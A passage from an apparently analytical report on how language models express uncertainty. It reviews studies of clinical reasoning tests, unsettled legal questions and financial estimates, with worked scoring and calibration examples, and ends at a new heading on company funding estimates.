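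In an invented item, a 62-year-old man has had a cough and fever for three days, and the doctor suspects bacterial pneumonia. A chest X-ray then comes back normal. Ten specialists rate how this changes the likelihood of pneumonia:

| Rating | Meaning | Specialists | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Much less likely | 2 | 0.33 |
| −1 | Less likely | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | No change | 2 | 0.33 |
| +1 | More likely | 0 | 0 |
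| +2 | Much more likely | 0 | 0 |

Under the usual scoring method, the credit for rating $k$ is

$$\text{credit}_k = \frac{n_k}{\max_j n_j},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of panel members who chose it. The most popular rating earns full credit, and the others earn credit in proportion to their support.

This keeps some of the disagreement that a single correct answer would erase, but it makes the scores easy to misread. If each of the ten specialists took the item, their average score would be

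$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.33 \approx 0.73.$$

A competent doctor would typically score well below 100% on this test, so a score of 68% doesn't mean what it would on a licensing exam and is more usefully compared with the scores of other people who took the same test. The scoring also doesn't reward test-takers for reporting how divided the panel was. Someone who always guesses the panel's most common rating gets full marks without indicating that four of the ten specialists disagreed.

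*ER-Reason* (2025), a test built from real emergency department notes, uses the same kind of item with a different answer key. Two emergency physicians rated each step independently, a third resolved their disagreements, and the resulting consensus became the right answer. If −1 were the consensus on the pneumonia item, a doctor who chose 0 would get no credit under exact-match scoring, even if a fifth of specialists also chose 0. Items based on real notes are more realistic, but a consensus key makes it harder to tell a model that is wrong from one that takes a respectable minority view.

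### Models compared with students and doctors

McCoy and colleagues published the largest script concordance test of language models in *NEJM AI* in 2025. It has 750 questions from ten collections in several countries and specialties. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, it compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors).

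OpenAI's o3 scored highest (67.8%), followed by GPT-4o (63.9%), o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (52.1%). On several of the exams, models that reason at length matched or outperformed the students but did not perform as well as senior residents or attending physicians. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* puts the models overall at about the level of first- or second-year medical students. All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

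McCoy and colleagues found that the models, especially those tuned for reasoning, chose extreme ratings too often. They also tended to change their answers when new information should have made no difference. The Gateway reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time.

One suggested explanation is that training a model to reason step by step makes it less flexible under uncertainty. The scores only partly support this. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, beat three reasoning models, and it had already beaten o1-preview by 5 points in an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*. But the highest score went to o3, which is also a reasoning model.

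McCoy and colleagues call the overuse of extreme ratings "striking overconfidence". This is a different thing from stating 90% confidence and being right 70% of the time, because the ratings describe how much a belief should change. In probability terms, the change follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{disease})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{no disease})}$$

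Suppose the doctor thought pneumonia was 60% likely before the X-ray (odds of 1.5). If a normal X-ray is 0.4 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, the odds fall to 0.6 and the probability to 37.5%. The scale doesn't specify whether that drop counts as "less likely" or "much less likely". A model could estimate the same drop as a panel but choose a different rating, and lose two thirds of the credit.

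The extreme ratings could reflect real overreaction or a different way of using the scale. One way to check would be to change every +2 to +1 and every −2 to −1 and score the answers again. If the models then scored as well as the doctors, the problem would lie mostly in how they use the scale. The models' failure to choose "no change" is better evidence of overreaction, because 0 means the same thing to everyone. But a model may treat a detail as relevant because an exam question mentions it.

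### Incomplete information and the differential diagnosis

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors keep several possibilities open early in a case and narrow them down as results arrive, so a good list is one way to express uncertainty.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models ranged from Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) to Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus (late 2025). Each case presented information in stages, with questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. A model that got one stage wrong still received the information for the next.

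According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

These two figures appear to come from different measures. The questions asked for all the answers that apply, and Rao and colleagues gave full credit only if a reply included every correct option and no incorrect one. The failure rate counts every other reply as a failure, however close it was. On this measure, the models failed more than 80% of the differential questions. They could also have failed a substantial share of the final diagnoses, since HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) gives that failure rate only as below 40%.

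The gap is much smaller when measured by the study's average accuracy. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90% for every model, and in a regression, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final diagnoses. These figures suggest roughly 70% to 80% accuracy on differential questions, which is consistent with a failure rate above 80% only if most of the failed lists were partly right.

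Long lists make strict scoring very hard to pass. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole list right only

$$0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$$

of the time, which is a failure rate of 80%. A final diagnosis usually has fewer correct options, so the same skill would produce far fewer failures. Differential diagnosis was still the weakest stage by either measure, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the scoring.

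The study's summary score, PrIME-LLM, is also easy to misread. It plots the accuracies $r_1$ to $r_5$ for the four stages and a fifth group of miscellaneous questions as the corners of a pentagon, and compares its area with that of a perfect one. This works out as

$$\text{PrIME} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} r_i\, r_{i+1}, \qquad r_6 = r_1,$$

so the score behaves like a squared accuracy. A model that was right 88% of the time in every domain would score 0.77, close to the top score of 0.78.

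Rao and colleagues interpret the weak differentials as a failure to preserve uncertainty, saying that models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers. The failure rate can't establish this, because a list failed if it either omitted a plausible disease or included an extra one. A model that includes an extra disease has kept too many possibilities open. Counting omitted and extra diagnoses separately would show which was more common. The models also gave no probabilities, so the study doesn't measure whether they were overconfident.

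The study did not include a comparison with doctors, and the researchers say they didn't design it for one. Experts can disagree about which diseases belong on an early list, and nobody knows how often a group of physicians would reproduce the manual's list exactly. Only one medical student graded each reply, matching its free text to the listed options.

Rao and colleagues probably held the models back by turning off web search and leaving optional reasoning modes disabled. Some models, such as o1, reason on every question regardless, but those with an optional mode ran without it. Models optimised for reasoning still had higher PrIME scores than the rest, averaging 0.76 against 0.67. The results describe a basic configuration that a hospital in late 2026 would have little reason to choose for difficult cases.

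One of the same models, o1, looks much better under a different scoring rule. In a study in *Science*, it listed possible diagnoses for 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%, according to epocrates. The lists were therefore quite informative, but a reader who treated the first diagnosis as nearly certain would have been badly overconfident.

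The same study also compared o1 with two attending physicians on real emergency patients. At triage, when information was scarcest, the model was right in 67% of cases and the physicians in 50% to 55%, according to allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. By admission, with the full workup available, the difference was no longer significant. This seems inconsistent with the idea that models fall behind doctors mainly when information is missing. But the comparison measured only accuracy, and a model can be more accurate than physicians and still be overconfident.

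### High accuracy in stepwise diagnosis

The best results for diagnosis from incomplete information come from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents that question the patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. Microsoft AI announced the results in October in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

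An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes how the journal cases work. The doctor or AI system starts with limited information and chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and releases only what the doctor or system requests. The system therefore has to identify what information is missing, which a fixed exam question doesn't require.

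The comparison favours the system in one respect. The study didn't include the specialists or teams who would normally handle such complex cases, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out. It also attributes much of the improvement to the underlying models, of which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. The test took place entirely in simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it didn't establish any effect on patients and that a hospital study is planned.

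Even with these limits, the results make it hard to claim that AI systems in general can't work through a case with incomplete information. Rao and colleagues tested models in a basic configuration and asked for complete lists of possible diagnoses, while Microsoft tested an elaborate system and scored its final diagnosis. Both findings can be right, because a system might start with a poor list and still order the tests that lead to the correct diagnosis.

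The main results cover accuracy and the cost of tests, and neither measures calibration. The system's decision to stop ordering tests implies some level of confidence, but nobody can compare that level with its accuracy unless the system reports it as a number. If it presents every diagnosis without a warning, 17% of its answers on the hard cases are confident errors.

Stepwise cases would be good for measuring calibration. Researchers could ask a model for the probability of its leading diagnosis after every new result and score those probabilities against the known answer. This would also show whether models overreact to new information, without relying on a panel's use of a five-point scale. This method would not cover disputes over treatment, because these cases involve only diagnosis.

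## Unsettled law

Unlike a difficult diagnosis, which later tests can usually resolve, a disputed point of law may have no accepted answer until a court rules, and even then the judges may disagree. Clients need advice before the ruling, so lawyers have to explain how the law is unsettled as well as which side is more likely to win.

### Four kinds of open question

The company from the first section wants to deduct a payment from its taxable income. The law on this could be unsettled in at least four ways, and a careful memo to the company would differ in each case.

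- No authority on point. No statute, regulation or case deals with this kind of payment. The memo says so, reasons from the closest cases and explains how the company's facts differ from theirs. (A model may cite the closest case as if it settled the matter, as many did when Demir removed the correct holding from the list.)
- Courts in conflict. Two appeals courts have read the statute in opposite ways. The memo first asks where the company would litigate, because a trial court has to follow the appeals court above it. If that court has ruled, the company has a fairly firm answer for now. If it hasn't, the memo sets out both readings, estimates which one the court is likelier to adopt, and warns that the Supreme Court may step in.
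- A vague standard. Everyone agrees that the company can deduct a "reasonable" payment, but competent lawyers disagree about whether $2 million is reasonable. The memo compares the payment with ones that courts have allowed and refused, and points out which facts matter most.
- A precedent under challenge. An old Supreme Court decision plainly allows the deduction, but the Court has agreed to reconsider it. The memo states the current rule, which still binds lower courts, describes the pending case and suggests precautions, such as setting aside money for the tax.

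A single percentage is especially misleading when courts disagree. A model's answer of "60%" may average a near-certain win in one part of the country and a near-certain loss in another, while a company asking the question only needs to know about the courts that would hear its case.

### Questions that split appeals courts

A dissent is good evidence that a question was unsettled, because judges who read the same briefs reached different answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) therefore built the set of 500 hard questions in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* from US federal appeals court decisions in which one of three judges dissented. They left out very short decisions, which tend to depend on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise.

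OpenAI's o1 turned each decision into a question of about 665 words, with three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. Its instructions were to make the two sides equally strong, to avoid hinting at the result, and to change the names, since the models had almost certainly seen the original decisions in training. The question was always which party should win.

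Three models from 2024 answered every question 20 times at temperature 0, which should make a model's answers as repeatable as possible. A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers named a different party from the rest.

| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Answers that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
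| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The companies don't publish enough about their systems to show why identical prompts gave different answers. One possible cause is that computers round numbers slightly differently when they do the same additions in a different order. A tiny difference can change one word early in a long analysis, which may then change the rest.

A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. In one case, all three models were inconsistent from run to run about whether a limit on commercial speech met the vague standard of being "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest. A client who received either answer would have seen a competent analysis with no sign that another run could favour the other side.

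Most of the instability was specific to individual models. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Instability is therefore a poor guide to which of these questions were hardest, although the study had no easy questions for comparison. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also ran o1 on 50 of the questions, with its temperature fixed at 1, and it was unstable on 14 of them (28%).

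### Why steadiness is weak evidence

Claude was by far the most consistent of the three models but was barely more accurate than a coin toss. It gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 questions, and the published figures imply that it matched the court on between 48% and 59% of those. A lawyer who got the same answer 20 times would have had little reason to trust it.

Even the small advantage over chance is doubtful. The paper's margins of error for the match rates, about 1 percentage point, assume that all 10,000 answers from a model are independent. But the 20 answers to each question are mostly repeats, so the effective sample is closer to 500 and the margins are closer to 4 points. With margins that wide, none of the three models clearly differs from 50%.

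Agreement between models was no more useful. GPT-4o and Claude named the same party 79% of the time. On a question with two possible answers, this and their individual match rates determine how often they were right when they agreed:

$$\frac{0.539 + 0.529 - (1 - 0.793)}{2 \times 0.793} \approx 0.54.$$

So a second opinion from the other model added almost nothing. The models may have agreed because they had similar training, or because o1's summaries favoured one side.

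However, a match rate near 50% doesn't show that the models reason badly about law. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two thirds of all judges favour side A on every question. Among panels of three that split 2–1, A wins two thirds of the time. A fourth judge, chosen at random, would match the panel's result with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.56.$$

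On these assumptions, a real judge would do only slightly better than Claude or GPT-4o. The models also had a harder task than the judges in one respect, because the summaries left out most of the record and presented the two sides as equally strong.

### Instability is different from overconfidence

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured instability but not overconfidence, and a model can have either problem without the other. A model that names party 1 in every run with 95% confidence is stable, but it is badly overconfident if courts agree with its answers to such questions half the time. A model that switches between the parties but always states 50% confidence is very unstable, though it may be well calibrated.

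The two are still connected. Suppose a model names one party in a share $s$ of its runs and the other party in the remaining $1-s$, where $s$ is at least one half. Only one party can be the right answer, so the share of right answers is either $s$ or $1-s$. Averaged over many questions, this gives

$$\text{accuracy} \le \text{mean answer agreement}.$$

Asking a model the same unsettled legal question repeatedly can reveal some overconfidence without anyone having to decide which side is right. If the model picks one side in 14 of 20 runs and the other side in 6, and states 95% confidence every time, its accuracy on that question can't be above 70%, whoever wins in court. The method can't rule out overconfidence, because a model that always gives the same answer to a given question passes even if it is usually wrong.

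### Later models

Newer models side with the court far more often, though the test may partly measure their memory of the cases. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 110 US Supreme Court cases that each had one majority opinion and one dissent. The models saw a summary of the facts and a yes-or-no legal question. They sided with the Court 91% of the time on average, from 77% for Qwen3.7-Flash to 97% for Claude Opus 5.

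These cases date from 2005 to 2025, and people have written about them extensively, so the models may have recognised them from the facts and recalled who won. The 91% therefore doesn't show that models have become good at unsettled questions, because a model can recall one ruling without being able to predict the next. Cases decided after a model's training would be a better test. The totals barely changed over three runs, which suggests that the newer models are steadier, but three runs could easily miss occasional changes on individual cases.

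A second experiment asked the models to see a case as a particular judge would. Zheng and colleagues gave them a profile of an unnamed judge's legal philosophy, which other models' labels of the judge's earlier opinions had supplied, and asked how that judge would answer. When the judge had written the Court's opinion, the models were right 83% of the time. When the judge had written the dissent, they were right only 41% of the time. The profile did help, since without it they had taken the dissenter's side in just 9% of answers. But they still usually gave the Court's answer for a judge who had rejected it, which is a weakness in an adviser who has to explain how a case could be lost. (A profile may also leave out whatever decided the judge's vote.)

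Models must also weigh the authorities and arguments that users supply. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested models on law that changes over time. The legal models had difficulty distinguishing useful citations from misleading ones and were overconfident when the supplied material was altered. This problem was worse in larger models. It is particularly risky when a precedent is under challenge, because an overruled case still reads as authoritatively as it did before.

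Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, study how much a model's decision depends on the quality of the advocates. They give models acting as judges arguments of varying quality on 15 questions that divided appeals judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A good judge should respond to strong arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. There is a similar risk in legal advice, where a client who describes only one side of a dispute may get an answer that reflects the description more than the law.

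### Snell and the ordinary meaning of words

Some legal disputes depend on what an everyday word means. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a homeowner had sued a landscaper over the installation of a ground-level trampoline. The landscaper's insurance policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define the word, and the insurer refused to pay for his defence.

Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court looked up "landscaping" in dictionaries, where one definition seemed to require natural features and another an aesthetic purpose. Neither fitted his own sense of the word, since a lit walkway isn't natural and regrading a yard may have no aesthetic purpose. He then asked ChatGPT, whose definition fitted better because it covered changes to land for "aesthetic or practical purposes". But the court decided the case on the landscaper's insurance application, which Alabama law made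 part of the contract. In it, he had stated that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment.

In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, the court had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) describes how Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the phrase's ordinary meaning ten times each. The wording varied a little, but the definitions consistently required bodily contact or a physical device. The court held that the gun was enough, and Newsom agreed. Consistent answers about a phrase's ordinary meaning can therefore be a bad forecast of how a court will apply it, even if the models are right about everyday English.

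Ordinary meaning is at least partly a matter of how people read a text, so researchers can test models against surveys. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) used 138 short insurance disputes, each of which about 30 people had already judged. In one, the question is whether a policy that covers "accessories" pays for a GPS device damaged in a car accident. Fifteen models answered each dispute in nine forms. Some forms reversed the order of "yes" and "no", some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and some added "not".

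Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment in all nine forms of the question. When the researchers replaced "covered" with "not covered" in the statement they asked Llama 3 70B to agree or disagree with, the share of disputes it judged to be covered shifted by more than 40 percentage points. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes, regardless of the facts, when asked the basic yes-or-no question.

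The count of 9 understates how consistent the best model was. GPT-4 gave the same judgment in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 disputes. The form that asked whether the model disagreed with a statement caused the most reversals, and several other troublesome forms contained a negation. A model that mishandles "disagree" may still have a settled view of what "accessory" means. Even without the four most troublesome forms, though, judgments were fully consistent in only a third of cases.

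The models' probabilities were also weakly related to people's judgments. Purushothama and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the share of people who answered "covered" each model's token probabilities could explain. With the best form of the question, this was 60% for GPT-4, 52% for the instruction-trained Llama 3 70B and at most 27% for every other model. GPT-4's probabilities could predict the majority's view in 83% of the disputes, but only with a cutoff fitted to the survey results. Always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61%. In one dispute, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages the walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage for a leak from an "internal source", but only 17% of people agreed.

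Most of these models had only basic training, sometimes followed by instruction training, and GPT-4 was the only commercial one. The researchers chose them partly to test Newsom's argument that models should know ordinary meaning because they have read so much ordinary English. The results are good evidence against that argument, but they can't show how current models would perform. Purushothama and colleagues summarise a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, which found that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in wording but still didn't match people's judgments well. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the best commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones but can still give implausible yes-or-no answers.

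### The argument that models collapse ambiguity

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that better accuracy wouldn't solve the main problem with using a model as Newsom did. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one of several legitimate readings of a term, bypassing the debate through which people normally decide its meaning. In *Snell*, this means treating "landscaping" as a word with one correct meaning that a good enough model can supply. Unlike most critics, who doubt that models are good enough, Gur-Arieh and colleagues doubt that there is one correct meaning to find.

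A judge would normally compare the possible readings, choose one and publish reasons that others can criticise or challenge on appeal. When asked whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, the model replied that it "can be considered part of landscaping", but it reached the opposite conclusion with other prompts. Each reply presented a choice between readings as if it were a fact about English. On this argument, unanimous agreement among models would not be reassuring, because it could make a disputed question look settled.

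The same problem can affect people who never go to court. The US tax authority has an automated assistant that asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that a taxpayer may rely on its answer and learn only later that courts disagree. A short explanation of why the case could go either way would have been more useful.

The argument explains well what a one-line answer leaves out, but it doesn't measure how often models leave it out. A prompt that demands "yes or no" also causes some of the collapse into one reading, and the same model might describe both readings if asked for advice. Judge Newsom's use of ChatGPT did limited harm because he had compared dictionary definitions first and the case was decided on the insurance application. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that models often have to pick one reading to be useful. Picking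 one is a serious problem when the user needed to know that there was a choice.

### Predicting terms that the parties wrote

The strongest evidence in favour of using models for interpretation comes from contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a clause in a real contract and asked readers to predict what it provided. The hidden clause gave them an answer to compare the predictions with. Critics, including Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), argue that no agreed answer exists for legal texts, so nobody can test whether a model interprets them correctly.

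In one contract, between a musician and a booking agency, the hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the show didn't take place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Readers learned that the musician had cancelled after an injury, then chose one of four answers about whether the agency should be paid. Across three contracts, ordinary readers were right 55% of the time, lawyers 59%, and six 2026 models 88%. Claude Opus 4.6 got every question right. On 119 other commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026, the models were right 87% of the time.

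All six models chose the right answer for 87 of the 119 contracts and the same wrong answer for only 2, so when they were unanimous they were right 98% of the time. On the split appeals cases, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 matched the court only 54% of the time when they agreed. The models and tasks differ, but so does the kind of question. A hidden clause is a fact, and the rest of the contract contains clues to it, whereas the appeals cases had already divided judges who had seen all the evidence.

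The models were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the normal legal or market rule, but about 60% of the time when it reversed that rule. A model could therefore be very confident that a client's contract contains the usual term when it doesn't.

Repeating the question wouldn't always have revealed the mistake. One contract let a bottle manufacturer charge a customer for unsold stock, and a follow-up question was what price it could charge. Of the 84 runs that had answered the main question correctly, 81 gave the same wrong price and none gave the right one. That wrong price appeared prominently elsewhere in the contract.

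Arbel and Hoffman propose that parties submit model predictions to a court as evidence, which the other side can challenge with its own prompts and models. In their example, a manufacturer reports that a model assigns 87% to one reading of the contract and 11% to another. But their experiments measured accuracy, not calibration, and a court would need evidence of calibration before it could accept these percentages as stated.

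They also acknowledge that the method reveals little about terms the parties disagreed on or didn't want a court to supply, and suspect that such terms account for most live contract disputes. The experiment is a good answer to the claim that legal interpretation can never be tested, but it mostly covers questions that have an answer. It doesn't show that a model can recognise when the parties never agreed on one.

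### Whether models tell clients that the law is open

The most useful test for a client would ask a model for ordinary written advice on an open legal question and check whether the model discloses that the question is open. Such tests are hard to find. The studies above mostly make models choose a party, an interpretation or an option, so they can't show what the models would explain in a memo.

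Scher comes closest, by testing whether GPT-4 Turbo could tell when a legal text was ambiguous. The model's assessment, based on token probabilities, differed from the court's in four of eight cases. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 84%. The courts' findings are also a debatable standard for grading the model, because judges set different thresholds for calling a text ambiguous.

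Two other tests cover part of the problem. *DLawBench* (2026) simulates legal consultations over several turns. Its error types include memos that fail to disclose litigation risk and memos that promise a win without adequate support. These categories would include some advice that hides a conflict between courts, but they also cover other risks, such as weak evidence. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, models labelled the legal philosophy in judges' opinions and could answer "hard to say". They chose this answer more often when the human annotators had disagreed, so they could tell to some extent which items were debatable. But labelling an opinion is a very different task from advising a client.

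A direct test could pair questions, much as Epstein did with Australian guidelines. One question in each pair would involve a current conflict between appeals courts, and the other a similar conflict that the Supreme Court has resolved. Lawyers would check whether the model's advice on the first question mentions the conflict, describes both sides fairly and identifies the rule that binds the client. They would also count how often a model presents the resolved question as open.

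## Financial questions and forecasts

A point of law is often unsettled because judges disagree. In finance, the answer is more often missing because nobody has published the figure or the event hasn't happened yet. The right way to express confidence depends on the question. Suppose an investor asks a model about a retail chain:

- What was its operating margin last year? The annual report contains the answer, so the model can give a figure and its confidence that the figure is right.
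- How much revenue does the average privately owned competitor have? No public document gives this, and any exact figure is almost certainly wrong. The model should give a range, such as £40 million to £60 million, and its confidence that the truth lies inside.
- Will the chain cut its dividend before June? The model should give a probability. (A forecast of an amount, such as next month's share return, needs a range.)

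Direct evidence on finance is more limited than on medicine. Of the studies discussed below, the most detailed one on filings used small models, the one on stock returns dates from 2024, and the main tests of ranges and event forecasts mostly cover other subjects.

### Facts in company filings

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three small open models on about 6,100 FinQA questions, which financial analysts wrote about the filings of S&P 500 companies. For each question, the model reads an excerpt with a table, finds the relevant values and uses them to calculate an answer, such as a percentage change. Wang then reran each question eight times and called the original answer confident if all eight reruns matched it. The last two columns were calculated from the published counts.

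| Model | Right overall | All eight reruns agreed | Wrong when all agreed | Share of all errors repeated in every rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 82% | 23% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.1% | 72% | 20% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 36% | 15% | 13% |

Rerunning a question would have exposed most of Llama's errors but fewer than half of Qwen's, although Qwen was more accurate. When every run gave the same answer, token probabilities and the model's own true-or-false judgment of its answer were little help in detecting errors, and the best of these signals had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.63. Errors were especially hard to catch when the model read the right figures but applied the wrong operation to them.

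Wang switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so these rates probably overstate the problem for current models. But newer models can also be overconfident when they answer questions from evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a more general test in which GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the "clean" condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

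Without a filing to read, a model relies on what it learned in training. Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, asked models more than 197,000 questions about the finances of US public companies. The models gave more correct answers about large companies and recent years, but they were also more likely to make up answers about them, so a company's being well known is a poor reason to trust a model's figures.

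### Questions with a missing premise

Accountants often can't answer a question until they know which rules apply, since international and US standards can treat the same transaction differently. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed conditions of this kind from English practice questions for financial analysts and Chinese ones for accountants, including questions on tax law.

One original question states that a government bond's yield will fall by 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point). The revised version omits the figure and asks how far the yield will fall, with options of 10, 20, 25 or 30 basis points. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 with a confidence of 85.

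The example is clearer than the overall scores. Dai and colleagues report consistent drops in performance when conditions are missing, but three of their five reasoning models did better on the revised questions. GPT-OSS-120B went from 78% to 89% in English and from 11% to 85% in Chinese, though the 11% is so low that it probably reflects a formatting problem. It's also unclear what counts as a right answer to a revised question. The bond question has no option for missing information, and the researchers made a further version by replacing "the correct answer" with "none of the above". A model may therefore score well partly by guessing the condition they removed.

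*FinTrust* (2025) graded written answers on a scale from 1 to 6. Eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored between 5.6 and 5.9 on answerable financial questions and between 3.1 and 4.5 on unanswerable ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the lowest score on the unanswerable questions. GPT-4.1 mini graded the two kinds of questions using different instructions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But all eight models scored lower on the unanswerable questions, which fits the medical results on missing facts.

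### What a 90% range should contain

Calibration for ranges is called coverage. If a model gives 100 ranges at 90% confidence, about 90 of them should contain the true value. If only 70 do, the ranges are too narrow and the model is overconfident. If 99 do, the ranges are probably wider than necessary. Even with perfect 90% coverage, the number of ranges in a set of 100 that contain the true value will typically differ from 90 by about 3 because of chance.

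Coverage alone is easy to fake. A model could answer 90 questions with "between zero and a trillion pounds" and the other 10 with a range that is obviously wrong, and its coverage would be exactly 90%. A useful score therefore also penalises width. The Winkler score does this with

$$W = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d,$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the ends of the range, $d$ is the distance by which the truth falls outside it (0 if it falls inside), and $\alpha$ is 0.1 for a 90% range. Lower is better. If the competitors' true average revenue is £63 million, the range from £40 million to £60 million scores $20 + 20 \times 3 = 80$. A range from £35 million to £65 million would have scored 30.

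Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built a test of coverage called FermiEval. It uses general estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, rather than financial questions. The answers are powers of ten, and the model gives a lower and an upper power as bounds. The main models were small: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model (the paper names Grok 3 mini in one place and Grok 4 Fast in another).

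On average, the language models' 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% when it asked for 95%, and 64% when it asked for 99%.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that the model has a reasonable distribution of possible answers but considers only a slice of it in each run. If the slice holds a share $\beta$ of the total probability, a range meant to have coverage $1-\alpha$ really has

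$$\beta(1-\alpha).$$

With $\beta = 0.65$, the three requests would produce coverage of 59%, 62% and 64%, close to GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage. This doesn't confirm the theory, because a model that gave ranges of its usual width whatever the prompt asked for would produce similar figures. But ranges built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities had coverage of 85%, 89% and 90%, so its stated ranges left out some of the uncertainty in its probabilities.

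FermiEval's result may not hold when models are given a range and asked for the probability that it contains the answer, since Michael and colleagues found that models were underconfident about wide ranges on LifeEval.

### Conformal adjustment

Anyone with a set of past estimates and their true answers can correct the coverage without changing the model. The method that Epstein and colleagues used is called conformal prediction:

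1. Collect the model's ranges for $n$ questions with known answers $y_i$.
2. For each one, calculate how far the truth fell outside the range: $s_i = \max(L_i - y_i,\; y_i - U_i)$. The score is negative if the truth fell inside.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Add that amount to both ends of every new range.

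With 99 past revenue estimates and a target of 90%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest score is £8 million, the range widens from £40–60 million to £32–68 million.

On FermiEval, the adjustment used 500 questions and was tested on another 500. It brought coverage close to the requested level for all three models. It also cut the Winkler scores of their 99% intervals by 54% to 62%, so the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width.

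The method guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ on average if the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Financial data often violate this condition. An adjustment based on three calm years will be too small in a crash, when an investor most needs the range to contain the actual outcome.

The adjustment also widens every range by the same amount, so it can't show which estimates are least reliable. Coverage could be 100% on easy questions and 70% on hard ones, and still average 90%. The adjustment can also make a range too wide to use. In FermiEval, adding one unit to each end multiplies the upper limit by ten and divides the lower limit by ten, and a range that wide would be useless for valuing a company.

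### Estimates of company funding

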